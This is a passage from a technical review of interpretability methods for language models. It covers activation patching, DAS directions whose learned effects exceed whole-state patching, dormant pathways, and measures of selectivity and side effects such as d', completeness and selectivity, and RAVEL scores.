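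Researchers then measure IIA on pairs that were not used in training. New pairings of words seen in training are a weak test, so holding out the words themselves is better. Even a perfect score does not show what the subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues reached 100% IIA for a variable recording whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", but closer analysis showed that the subspace contained the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them.

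A patch also lowers the loss if it produces the right answer by any route. Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted extra pathways in pretrained models that are inactive on every benchmark prompt. On a gender task, where some of these pathways were visible in individual units, they accounted for most of the effect in 81 to 100% of successful DAS interventions. When Liu kept DAS out of the subspace the model actually uses, it still succeeded, mostly through the planted pathways. This shows that DAS will find such pathways if they exist, but not how often they exist in ordinary models.

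### The sentiment direction of 2023

Tigges and colleagues applied these methods to their movie reviews. At each layer, they used the activations at the adjectives to look for a sentiment direction in five ways: logistic regression, the mean difference, DAS, the main axis of variation (PCA), and the line between the centres of two clusters (k-means). In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarities between these directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, compared with at most 0.02 for a random direction.

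Tigges and colleagues then patched Pythia-1.4B along each direction. The template reviews contained new adjectives, and the directions had not been fitted to verbs. The natural reviews came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of human-labeled one-sentence film reviews. They kept the phrases that the model classified correctly and paired phrases of equal token length, which gave 460 pairs. The table shows the best layer for each score.

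| Direction | Templates: share of total effect | Templates: flipped | Natural: share of total effect | Natural: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Mean difference | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

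The directions found without using the model's output produced well over half of the total effect on the templates, which is strong evidence that the model responds to them. The DAS score is harder to interpret because it is larger than the effect of replacing the whole review. Tanyel and Ayvaz have since re-examined it.

All of the effects shrink on natural text. Flip rates fall especially far because, when the two margins are of similar size, a patch has to cover about half of the total effect to flip an answer. Some of the loss probably occurs because the paired phrases have the same number of tokens but are not minimal pairs, so the patch may copy an adjective's coordinate to the position of "the". Overfitting also contributes. DAS with three dimensions instead of one scored about the same on the templates (110.2%) but lower on natural reviews (35.9%).

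In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues traced the template task to nine attention heads. Patching all directions in this circuit at the adjective and the verb moved the margin 75% of the way to the other answer and flipped 97% of the answers. Patching only the sentiment direction moved the margin 54.8% of the way and flipped 58.3% of the answers, so this direction accounted for nearly three quarters of the circuit's effect on the margin.

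Tigges and colleagues also found that sentiment collects at tokens with no sentiment of their own, such as punctuation. They had Pythia-2.8B read short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, and predict whether one of the two felt excited or nervous about a gala. They held the attention patterns fixed, so that the heads kept reading from the same positions, and patched the vectors that the heads copy. Patching the phrases about parties together with their commas reduced the margin by 75%. Patching the words alone reduced it by 38%, and patching the commas alone reduced it by 37%. When irrelevant text followed each statement, the full stops that ended the statements mattered more. Their effect rose from 0.29 times the words' effect with no extra text to 1.15 times with 22 extra tokens.

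Natural reviews gave a similar result. Tigges and colleagues ablated the DAS directions at every token and layer in reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62% and the margin fell by 71%, while ablating random directions changed each by less than 1%. Ablating the DAS directions only at commas lowered both by 18%. Tigges and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the directions' effect passes through commas, which is true for accuracy (18 of 38 points), but the share for the margin is only about a quarter (18 of 71). Replacing the full activations at commas with an average did about as much damage as ablating only the directions there, which suggests that the directions carry most of what the model uses from commas in this task.

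Tigges and colleagues wondered whether they had found one universal sentiment direction or only the main axis shared by several more specific directions. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this question by holding the event in a text fixed while varying how the sentiment is used.

### Tone of voice in speech models

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, combined patching with steering in four audio-language models, which pass recorded speech through an audio encoder into a language model. The models classified prosody (the pitch, timing and loudness of speech), for example by deciding whether a speaker sounded neutral or angry. The recordings formed minimal pairs in sound, each pair having the same speaker and the same or nearly the same words.

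The models often gave the wrong answer even when their activations contained the right one. On questions and statements with matching words, three of the models achieved only 30 to 36% of the recall improvement gained by describing the intonation in the text prompt. The fourth, DeSTA2.5-Audio, called every clip a statement unless the prompt described the intonation.

Peng and Nuchged chose the layer where the model's output matrix best separated the classes and intervened at the position where the answer begins. Adding the mean difference between two classes raised the log odds of the intended answer in all 18 combinations of model and contrast, by 0.29 to 3.20 per class gap. They then replaced the whole activation with one from a recording of the opposite class, in both directions. On one set of emotional recordings, all 16 average shifts had the predicted sign. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the shifts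 were $+1.3$ and $-1.3$ for neutral and angry speech.

The patching and steering results agree most closely in Qwen2.5-Omni, where a patch had about the same effect as steering by one class gap along the mean difference. In Audio-Flamingo-3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio, patches shifted the log odds by 3.3 to 5.2, while the steering slopes were 1.8 to 2.9. The mean difference may carry only part of the signal in those two models. Patching only the coordinate along the mean difference, on the same pairs, would have tested this.

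Steering also raised Qwen2.5-Omni's recall, the share of angry clips it recognised as angry, from 0.366 to 1.000 at a strength of two gaps. But Peng and Nuchged found that large enough steps also push clips of the other class over the boundary, and they describe the effect as a bias towards one answer rather than a recovery of the correct one. Editing a few dozen sparse features raised recall in much the same way.

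The chosen layers are late, which limits what the patches can show. For DeSTA2.5-Audio on the emotional recordings, the chosen layer was 32 of 32. Only the final normalisation and the output matrix follow it, so copying the activation reproduces the other recording's answer. Reading that layer through the output matrix gives the model's log odds. If those log odds rank the clips well but the answers are still wrong, the most likely fault is a constant offset towards one answer rather than a signal that the model fails to use.

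## When a learned patch exceeds the model's own effect

Copying one learned direction of an activation can change a model's answer more than copying the whole activation. The sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues learned with DAS scored 109.8% on template reviews, on a scale where replacing the whole review scores 100%. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that copying the whole activation just before the output moved the margin by exactly the total effect, while copying a single direction learned with DAS moved it three times as far. A larger effect is therefore not stronger evidence that a direction carries the sentiment, because part of an activation can't carry more of it than the whole.

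### A patch through a dormant direction

A patch can produce the expected answer through a direction that the model does not normally use. To show how, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a toy network that copies a number $x$ from its input to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = x\,(1, 0, 1), \qquad y = 0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + h_3.$$

$h_1$ is causally disconnected, meaning that the output does not depend on it. $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it is 0 for every input but would affect the output if it changed. Only $h_3$ carries $x$ to the output.

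If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the activations are $(1,0,1)$ and $(5,0,5)$. Copying the source's coordinate along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ into the base adds 2 to both $h_1$ and $h_2$, which gives $(3,2,1)$. The output is then $2\times2+1=5$, the same as the source's, even though $h_3$ has not changed. The patch has used a difference in $h_1$, which does not affect the output, to change $h_2$, which does affect it but does not vary with the input.

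An MLP layer can have many such directions. In GPT-2 small, its hidden activation has 3,072 coordinates and its output has 768, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation do not affect the output. Makelov and colleagues studied this model on the task of completing a sentence about John and Mary with the right name. In an MLP layer that earlier research had found to contribute little to the task, they used DAS to learn a direction for the order of the two names. They then copied activations at the last token from a prompt with the names in the opposite order, aiming to make the model choose the wrong name. Both prompts call for the same name, so the table gives shares of the original margin, not of the total effect.

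| Part copied | Fall in the margin | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% (a rise) | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of it that the main name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The learned MLP direction loses most of its effect without the disconnected part, and copying the whole MLP activation does not reduce the margin. These results come from new names and sentence templates, so the direction does not depend on particular training examples. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random matrices, so such a direction can exist even if the layer has learned nothing relevant.

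They consider the residual-stream direction faithful to the model's computation. Removing the part that the name-copying heads cannot read leaves most of the direction's effect intact, and the direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one to which those heads' attention is most sensitive. They therefore recommend learning directions in the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the patch at that position.

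### The reply and the remaining dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that removing the disconnected part can also make a good direction look bad. In the toy network, the good direction is $(0,0,1)$, the third unit. The output depends only on the activation's component along $(0,2,1)$, so removing the disconnected part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. With the inputs 1 and 5, patching along this remainder raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is only 20% of the original effect.

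However, this loss occurs because the remainder has a length of 0.45 instead of 1. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the full output of 5, whereas Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger. The test still cannot tell the two directions apart in the toy network, because the misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ has the same remainder after rescaling and also passes. This objection applies less to the GPT-2 result. According to Wu and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues' code does rescale the remainder, and the effect still fell from 46.7% to 13.5%.

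Wu and colleagues also interpret a flip rate of 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a percentage fall in the margin can be large when the margin is tiny. If the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the margin would halve with no practical effect. But the average margin in this task is about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7% is substantial. They have a stronger criticism of an experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The direction may have learned only to produce one particular answer.

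The two groups also disagree about what to call an effect like that of the MLP direction. Wu and colleagues see well-supported cases as evidence of "latent causal structure", not as illusions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer could contain two signals that normally cancel and that the patch separates. They consider this unlikely, partly because the same construction should work in almost any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They also acknowledge that rotating the toy network's axes gives the misleading direction the role of the faithful one, so their interpretation depends on treating layers and attention heads as meaningful units. On either interpretation, copying the layer's whole activation does not move the answer towards the wrong name.

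### Why a part can exceed the whole

Whole-state patching involves no training, so Tanyel and Ayvaz use it as the reference for learned effects. Its effect is known to be exactly $T$ at a complete cut, a site through which every difference between the two inputs must pass to reach the output. All positions of one layer form a complete cut if the inputs have the same length. The readout, which is the last block's output at the final position, is also a complete cut.

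A single word's position is usually a partial cut, because the output also depends on other positions. The effect of whole-state patching there can be smaller or larger than $T$. In Pythia-410M, copying the activations at the adjective and the verb produced about 120% of $T$ at layers 14 and 15. The right reference for a learned patch at a partial cut is the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, which Tanyel and Ayvaz call $G$.

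To see how a part can exceed the whole, let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the change in the activation and $w$ the gradient of the margin. Copying the coordinate along $d$ adds $d\,d^\top\Delta$, so to first order its effect is

$$e(d) = (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta).$$

For a full set of perpendicular unit directions $d_1, \dots, d_D$, the matrices $d_i d_i^\top$ add up to the identity, which gives

$$\sum_i e(d_i) = w^\top\Big(\sum_i d_i d_i^\top\Big)\Delta = w^\top\Delta.$$

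The right-hand side is the first-order effect of copying the whole state. The effect of copying one direction therefore exceeds it exactly when the effects of the other directions sum to a negative number.

Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example in which the state changes by $\Delta = (1,0)$ and the gradient is $w = (1,1)$. The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between them, 22.5 degrees from each.

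| Part copied | Change in the state | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction of the state change | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Halfway direction | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Perpendicular to the halfway direction | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The two inputs have the same second coordinate, but copying along the halfway direction changes it by 0.354. Also copying along the perpendicular direction would undo this change. The halfway patch has a larger effect because it leaves out this correction, not because it isolates the property more cleanly. If the gradient is $(0,1)$ instead, copying the whole state has no effect, but copying along the new halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues describe this pattern.

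When all pairs share one gradient direction, the largest possible effect depends only on the angle $\theta$ between that direction and the average change in the state:

$$\frac{\text{largest effect}}{\text{whole-state effect}} = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

The formula gives 1.207 at 45 degrees and about 3.3 at 79.7 degrees, the median angle in two-answer tasks at the readout. The prediction was calculated from the training pairs before any direction was learned, and its median error per model was 2.1 to 5.6%. That range excludes Gemma-2-9B, whose logits pass through a nonlinear cap.

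### How the training objective sets the effect

Whether a method finds a direction whose effect exceeds the model's own depends on the training objective. DAS with cross-entropy keeps rewarding a higher probability of the source's answer even after the margin reaches the source's value. A squared-error loss with target $T$ penalises exceeding $T$.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared these losses at the readout in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, starting from the same random directions. Cross-entropy DAS exceeded $T$ in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, with median effects per model between $1.64\,T$ and $3.00\,T$. With the squared-error loss, which is expected to end up near $T$ because it targets $T$, the median distance from $T$ was 3.0%. Since the model and the data stayed the same, the comparison shows that the excess comes from the direction learned with the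 cross-entropy objective.

Testing on new examples does not remove the excess if the direction shifts all of them in the same way. On new RAVEL benchmark prompts about attributes such as the language spoken in a city, cross-entropy DAS exceeded $T$ in 223 of the 224 cases where the search for the largest effect had also exceeded $T$.

Inside the network, the whole-state effect has to be measured separately at each site, meaning each combination of word position and layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz did this at 18,221 sites in six models with up to a billion parameters. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them, by a median of $0.14\,T$. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most of those changes were small (median $0.04\,T$).

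Changing the objective also removed most of the excess here, but only when the target was $G$, the effect of whole-state patching at the same site. Patches trained toward $G$ had effects close to it, as did the untrained mean difference. Patches trained with a squared-error loss toward the full $T$ still exceeded $G$ by a median of $0.09\,T$, compared with $0.11\,T$ for cross-entropy.

Much of the excess comes from changes in attention. At the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole activation from the source run moved the margin by $0.09\,T$, while patching the DAS direction moved it by $0.86\,T$. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their values from the base run, the DAS effect fell to $0.09\,T$. Across all sites, holding the weights fixed removed 58% of the total excess but preserved 90% of the effect of copying the whole activation. Patching a learned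 direction at a word can apparently make later positions attend to that word much more than copying its whole activation does.

### Two published results revisited

The training objective also affects comparisons between methods. CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark by Arora and colleagues, ranks direction-finding methods by their effects on 29 grammatical tasks. In its published results, DAS scores a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as whole-state patching, depending on the model's size. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swaps the base and source token positions, which affects 19 of the tasks. After they corrected this, mean differences and probes came close to whole-state patching on those tasks, but DAS still exceeded it on all 19 at each of the five model sizes they re-ran.

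They then measured whole-state patching at the sites where DAS scored best. Nearly all of DAS's lead came from effects beyond those of whole-state patching at the same sites, so the lead does not show that DAS had found better sites. CausalGym's conclusion about the path one grammatical signal takes through Pythia-1B held up, because it matched the sites where whole-state patching had its largest effects.

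Scoring by flipped answers does not solve the problem. In 555 of the 1,103 readout cases where DAS exceeded $T$, it also flipped significantly more answers than whole-state patching. In another 317, both methods flipped every answer, so the flip rate could not reveal the excess.

The 109.8% sentiment score is not reliably above that of whole-state patching. Tigges and colleagues trained the direction only at the adjective but applied it at every position of a layer, which is a complete cut. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment in the same model from three random starting points and obtained a mean of 114.7%, with a 95% range of 85.0% to 137.4%. Scores in six other models ranged from 79.0% to 198.8%, and none was clearly above 100% after Tanyel and Ayvaz allowed for the small number of training runs. They chose that allowance after seeing some of the results, including the first run of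 the model with the highest score.

### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose three steps for reporting any learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site. Also measure how much the site adds when another region of the same layer is copied too, since some words matter only in combination. On the training pairs, choose whichever version has the larger effect, then measure it on the test pairs.
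2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is significantly above 1, attribute the excess to the choice of direction, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the reference is not significantly above zero, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

They also recommend holding attention fixed to see how much of the learned effect depends on it. The table shows results of the check for "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" in Qwen2.5-0.5B, except for the last row, which uses a different template ending in "and I felt very". All effects are multiples of $T$.

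| Site | DAS effect | Whole-state reference | Ratio | DAS effect with attention held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 (exact) | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I" before "cherished", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | – | 0.006 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | – | 0.43 |

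By the whole-state reference, "sweet" in layer 8 is more important than "cherished" in layer 10, but the DAS effect alone suggests the opposite. In the last row, copying the site's whole activation has almost no effect, yet the DAS effect alone would look like strong evidence that the model uses the site.

The check measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction represents the property. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so its ratio is 1. In their GPT-2 experiment, the residual-stream direction they consider faithful has a larger effect than the whole state, so its ratio would be above 1. A direction trained to match the whole-state effect would also have a ratio near 1 by design. A good ratio removes one reason for doubt, but researchers still need other evidence of what the direction represents.

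The reference could also miss an effect that requires three or more regions together. The experiments cover activation patching in base models, so their figures do not apply directly to steering or ablation.

### Harmless and harmful departures from natural activations

Patching can move activations away from natural ones, and an inflated effect is one symptom of this broader problem. Grant and colleagues call the shift harmless if later layers do not respond to it, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

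One of their examples uses mean-difference steering in a small network with four inputs. The network assigns an input to class A if any of its hidden units is active. One of these units computes

$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

The activations for class A are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and those for class B are $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. This unit is 0 for all four, so it does not affect ordinary classifications. Adding the mean difference, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to the first class B activation gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, which raises the unit's value to 0.5 and changes the answer to A. No other unit is active, so the entire effect comes from a unit that no class A input activates. For the second class B activation, the same edit changes the answer through a unit that class A does use, a difference that averaging over the two cases would hide.

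Grant and colleagues show that the edit no longer changes the answer if the edited activation is moved back into the region between the two class A activations. But in this example, that moves it exactly to the class A average, which the network does not classify as A either. The edit's failure to change the answer there is therefore weak evidence that the original effect was artificial.

A hidden pathway may also affect other answers. In an extended version of the network, the same edit gives A in some contexts but a third class, C, in others where the unedited network would not choose C. Testing only the first set of contexts would miss this. The result is compatible with the claim that the edit can produce A in the tested contexts, but it undermines the claim that the model normally reaches A this way.

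Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training to reduce such departures. The penalty keeps patched activations close to natural ones that have the intended property. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the departure without lowering the share of expected answers. They caution that hidden pathways may remain even when departures are smaller.

Liu's experiments with planted pathways support this caution. On the gender task, two common measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying patches that succeeded through a planted pathway, with AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46. Those patches were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the others. Liu got better results by limiting later MLP neurons to their ranges in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the margin disappeared. This test reached AUROCs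 of 0.82 to 1.00 when a pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges, but it was much less reliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu found that at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. This may be compatible with the thousands of sites where Tanyel and Ayvaz found that a learned patch had an effect but a whole-state patch did not, because Liu's test limits only MLP neurons at the final position and could miss an effect that depends on altered attention. Hidden pathways may also be more common in some models. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of DAS's successes on subject-verb agreement depended on unusual neuron values when Liu kept DAS away from the main directions at the final token.

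### Maps that can fit any hypothesis

DAS only rotates the activation space before copying part of it. A researcher could instead use a nonlinear map, copy some of its outputs, and invert the map to get a new activation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently powerful map can align any neural network with any algorithm. A successful patch that uses such a map is therefore no evidence that the network uses that algorithm.

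Suppose the hypothesis about the movie reviews is that the model judges the adjective and the verb separately, then combines the judgments. If the activation still identifies both words, an unrestricted map can compute both judgments itself. After the researcher swaps one judgment, the inverse map can return an activation that leads to the predicted answer. The test can therefore succeed even if the model never makes either judgment.

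Restricting the map to linear functions prevents this, but Sutter and colleagues argue that without that restriction there is no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. The restriction could also hide a real nonlinear representation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that small recurrent networks can have such representations, but no pretrained large language model is known to use one for a causal variable. The lack of known cases may partly reflect the fact that most studies use linear maps. Linear maps can still produce inflated effects, since a single linear direction is enough to do so.

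## Measuring a selective effect

A patch can match the size of the model's own effect and still change many other outputs. To show that an intervention is selective, researchers have to measure the outputs that should stay the same as well as the one that should change. They also need to measure the effects of similar edits along unrelated directions.

### Lost discrimination and shifted bias

A model's accuracy can fall because it no longer tells the classes apart, or because it has become biased toward one answer. Suppose a model classifies 90% of favourable reviews and 10% of unfavourable ones as favourable, and that two interventions, A and B, each lower its accuracy to 60%.

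| | Favourable reviews called favourable | Unfavourable reviews called favourable | Accuracy | $d'$ | AUROC of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 90% | 10% | 90% | 2.56 | 0.965 |
| Intervention A | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.51 | 0.640 |
| Intervention B | 20% | 0.03% | 60% | 2.56 | 0.965 |

The measure $d'$ comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception. If $H$ and $F$ are the shares in the first two columns,

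$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. For example, $z(0.9) = 1.28$ and $z(0.1) = -1.28$.

If the margins in each class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, their averages without an intervention are $+1.28$ and $-1.28$. Intervention B subtracts 2.12 from every margin. Adding 2.12 back would restore every answer, so the margins still separate the classes as well as before. Intervention A moves the averages to $+0.25$ and $-0.25$, and adding a constant to every margin can't restore the gap between them. Judged by flip rate alone, B would seem more important, since it flips about 40% of the answers and A flips 30% if it moves all margins in a class equally.

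Calculating $d'$ from the answers assumes normal distributions with equal spread, and it fails at extreme rates. Given 200 unfavourable reviews, the model would probably call none of them favourable under B, so the measured rate would be 0, and $z(0)$ is minus infinity. The AUROC of the margins avoids both problems.

Testing in both directions also helps to separate the effect of the copied sentiment from a bias towards one label. Suppose that copying the unfavourable coordinate into favourable reviews changes the margin by $\Delta_+ = -2.5$, while the reverse patch changes it by $\Delta_- = +0.5$. Half the difference, $(\Delta_- - \Delta_+)/2 = 1.5$, is the part that depends on the copied sentiment. Half the sum, $(\Delta_+ + \Delta_-)/2 = -1$, is a shift towards "terrible" whichever sentiment the patch copies. A study that reported only the first patch would give an effect of 2.5, which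 combines the two.

Adding and subtracting a direction can have opposite effects on the margin even when the steering effect is not selective. A direction that only makes the word "great" more likely raises the margin when a researcher adds it and lowers the margin when they subtract it. To rule this out, the researcher needs to test the direction on a question in which the same words mean something else.

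### Outputs that should stay the same

No single side-effect measure covers every kind of damage.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Another classification of the same text, such as its topic or tense | Loss of other information about the text | Loss of any property that nobody tested |
| A different question with the same answer words | A general push towards one of the words | Damage that favours neither word |
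| Share of valid answers, or their total probability | Replies that are neither answer | A swap of one valid answer for the other |
| Divergence between the next-token distributions before and after the edit | Any change in the next token's probabilities | Whether the change was intended, and errors in later tokens |
| Loss on ordinary text | Widespread damage to language modelling | Damage to one skill or to rare inputs |

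Zhao and colleagues used the second measure when they asked about harm in a way that reversed the usual link between judgment and wording. The divergence is easiest to interpret on prompts whose answer should stay the same, because on other prompts it also includes the change the intervention was meant to cause.

The margin cannot replace the third measure. If the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" fall from 0.60 and 0.03 to 0.006 and 0.0003, the margin stays at 3.0, but the model now almost always produces some other word. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, therefore separate two quantities. If the valid answers have probabilities $p_i$, their total is $Z = \sum_i p_i$ and the split between them is $q_i = p_i / Z$. For a target split $\tau$, the cross-entropy is then

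$$-\sum_i \tau_i \log p_i = -\sum_i \tau_i \log q_i - \log Z.$$

Because of the last term, training a patch with this loss rewards a subspace for making the valid answers more likely overall, even if the split between them does not improve. Muratore and Mathis also use a version without this term, and another that keeps $Z$ at its value in the base run.

General language loss is a poor substitute for testing particular skills. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) compared two edits of equal length in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M. One rotated each activation towards a random direction, and the other changed only its length. With edits of length 5, where the activations had lengths of 15 to 25, rotation raised the loss by 3.76, which takes the perplexity from about 61 to 2,600, but accuracy at choosing the sentence with the correct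 verb form fell only from 89.5% to 87.9%. Rescaling raised the loss by 0.70 but lowered that accuracy to 69.1%. Measuring only the loss would therefore have wrongly suggested that rotation did more damage to verb agreement. Vardhan and Teja found different patterns in models with another kind of normalisation, so this ranking may not generalise.

Longer replies also need quality checks. When Srivastav steered Qwen at its last layer, almost all the output was in Chinese at every strength above zero, but the replies tended to collapse into repetitive loops. The share of Chinese characters does not show this, so Srivastav also measured repeated phrases and token entropy. In one example from Llama, steering turned a Spanish refusal of a harmful request into an English one. This suggests that the edit did not change the model's decision to refuse, although one example cannot show how often that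 happens.

Researchers should decide which outputs count as unrelated before they see the results, especially if properties are correlated. For example, changing a review's sentiment should probably also change the model's prediction of whether the reviewer would recommend the film. A researcher who decides afterwards can call that change a natural consequence or a side effect, depending on which conclusion they prefer. Galeone and colleagues fixed their test categories before intervening. To check whether steering made the model refuse questions about real things, they used 25 easy questions, 20 obscure ones and 10 about real places whose names sound invented, such as Vanuatu. The last two groups are the most likely to reveal unnecessary refusals.

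### Completeness and selectivity

Side effects can also be measured in the activation itself. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) studied how BERT chooses the verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". Their interventions targeted the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") and were meant to preserve the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"), which should not affect the choice.

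The two properties are correlated in ordinary text, so a probe for one may partly rely on the other. Canby and colleagues therefore trained separate validation probes on a sample in which the properties were independent. They kept the correlation in the data used for the interventions, to see what harm it did.

They define two scores from the validation probes' predictions. Completeness measures how close the prediction for the target property comes to the intended one. For a counterfactual intervention, which changes singular to plural or the reverse, it is

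$$C = 1 - \text{TV}(\hat P, P^*),$$

where $\hat P$ is the probe's prediction after the edit and $P^*$ gives the new value a probability of 1. TV is the total variation distance, which for two values is the difference in the probability of either one. For a removal, $P^*$ gives all $k$ values equal probability, and the distance is multiplied by $k/(k-1)$ so that the score still runs from 0 to 1. Selectivity, $S$, is 1 minus the distance between the predictions for the other property before and after the edit, divided by the largest distance possible.

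Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness $C$ and selectivity $S$, $2CS/(C+S)$. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but no completeness, so its reliability is 0. The table shows each method at its most reliable setting in BERT's last layer.

| Method | Kind of intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, counterfactual | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
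| FGSM | Nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 |
| PGD | Nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 |
| INLP | Linear, removal | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| RLACE | Linear, removal | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves each activation to the other side of their boundaries instead of projecting it onto them. The nonlinear methods change the activation along the gradient of a small neural probe until the probe predicts the opposite value. These nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. Without intervention, BERT chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time. AlterRep reversed almost all of its choices at most intervention strengths.

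Canby and colleagues conclude that removal may not be an effective way to test what a model uses. They point out that every English subject is singular or plural, so an activation with number removed matches no real input. But their completeness score can underrate removal, because it depends on the validation probe's confidence rather than its accuracy. If an edit erased number entirely but left the probe predicting "singular" with a probability of 0.9 for every sentence, completeness would be only 0.2. Refitting the probe on the edited activations would show whether any information about number remained. The score can also overrate counterfactual edits, because it does not penalise pushing an activation far beyond what real plural subjects produce.

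*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applies the scores to Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M. It reports higher reliability for a method that needs no probe and moves the activation along the gradient of the margin between two words, such as "are" and "is". At the last layer, this gradient is the difference between the two words' rows in the output matrix, so the edit favours the new word by construction. High reliability therefore shows that the method edits well, but doesn't establish that the model used a representation of grammatical number to choose its original answer.

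### Changing one attribute and preserving others

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure selectivity through the model's answers. Their benchmark, *RAVEL*, covers five kinds of entity, such as cities and Nobel laureates, each with at least four attributes. To test a subspace for a city's continent, they copy its coordinates from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris. The model should then answer "Asia" when asked which continent Paris is in, but still answer "French" when asked what language people in Paris speak.

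The Cause score is the share of questions about the target attribute whose answer changes to the source's value. The Iso score is the share of questions about other attributes whose answer stays the same. The Disentangle score, shown here for Llama2-7B as a percentage, is the average of the two.

| Method | New entities | New prompt wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
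| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask over neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Mask over neurons, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, multi-task | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An edit that does nothing would have a Cause score near 0 and an Iso score equal to the model's usual accuracy, so its average could be as high as 50%. Several methods in the table are therefore not clearly better than leaving the model alone. Studies also need to report both scores because larger subspaces generally raised Cause and lowered Iso, a trade-off that the average doesn't show.

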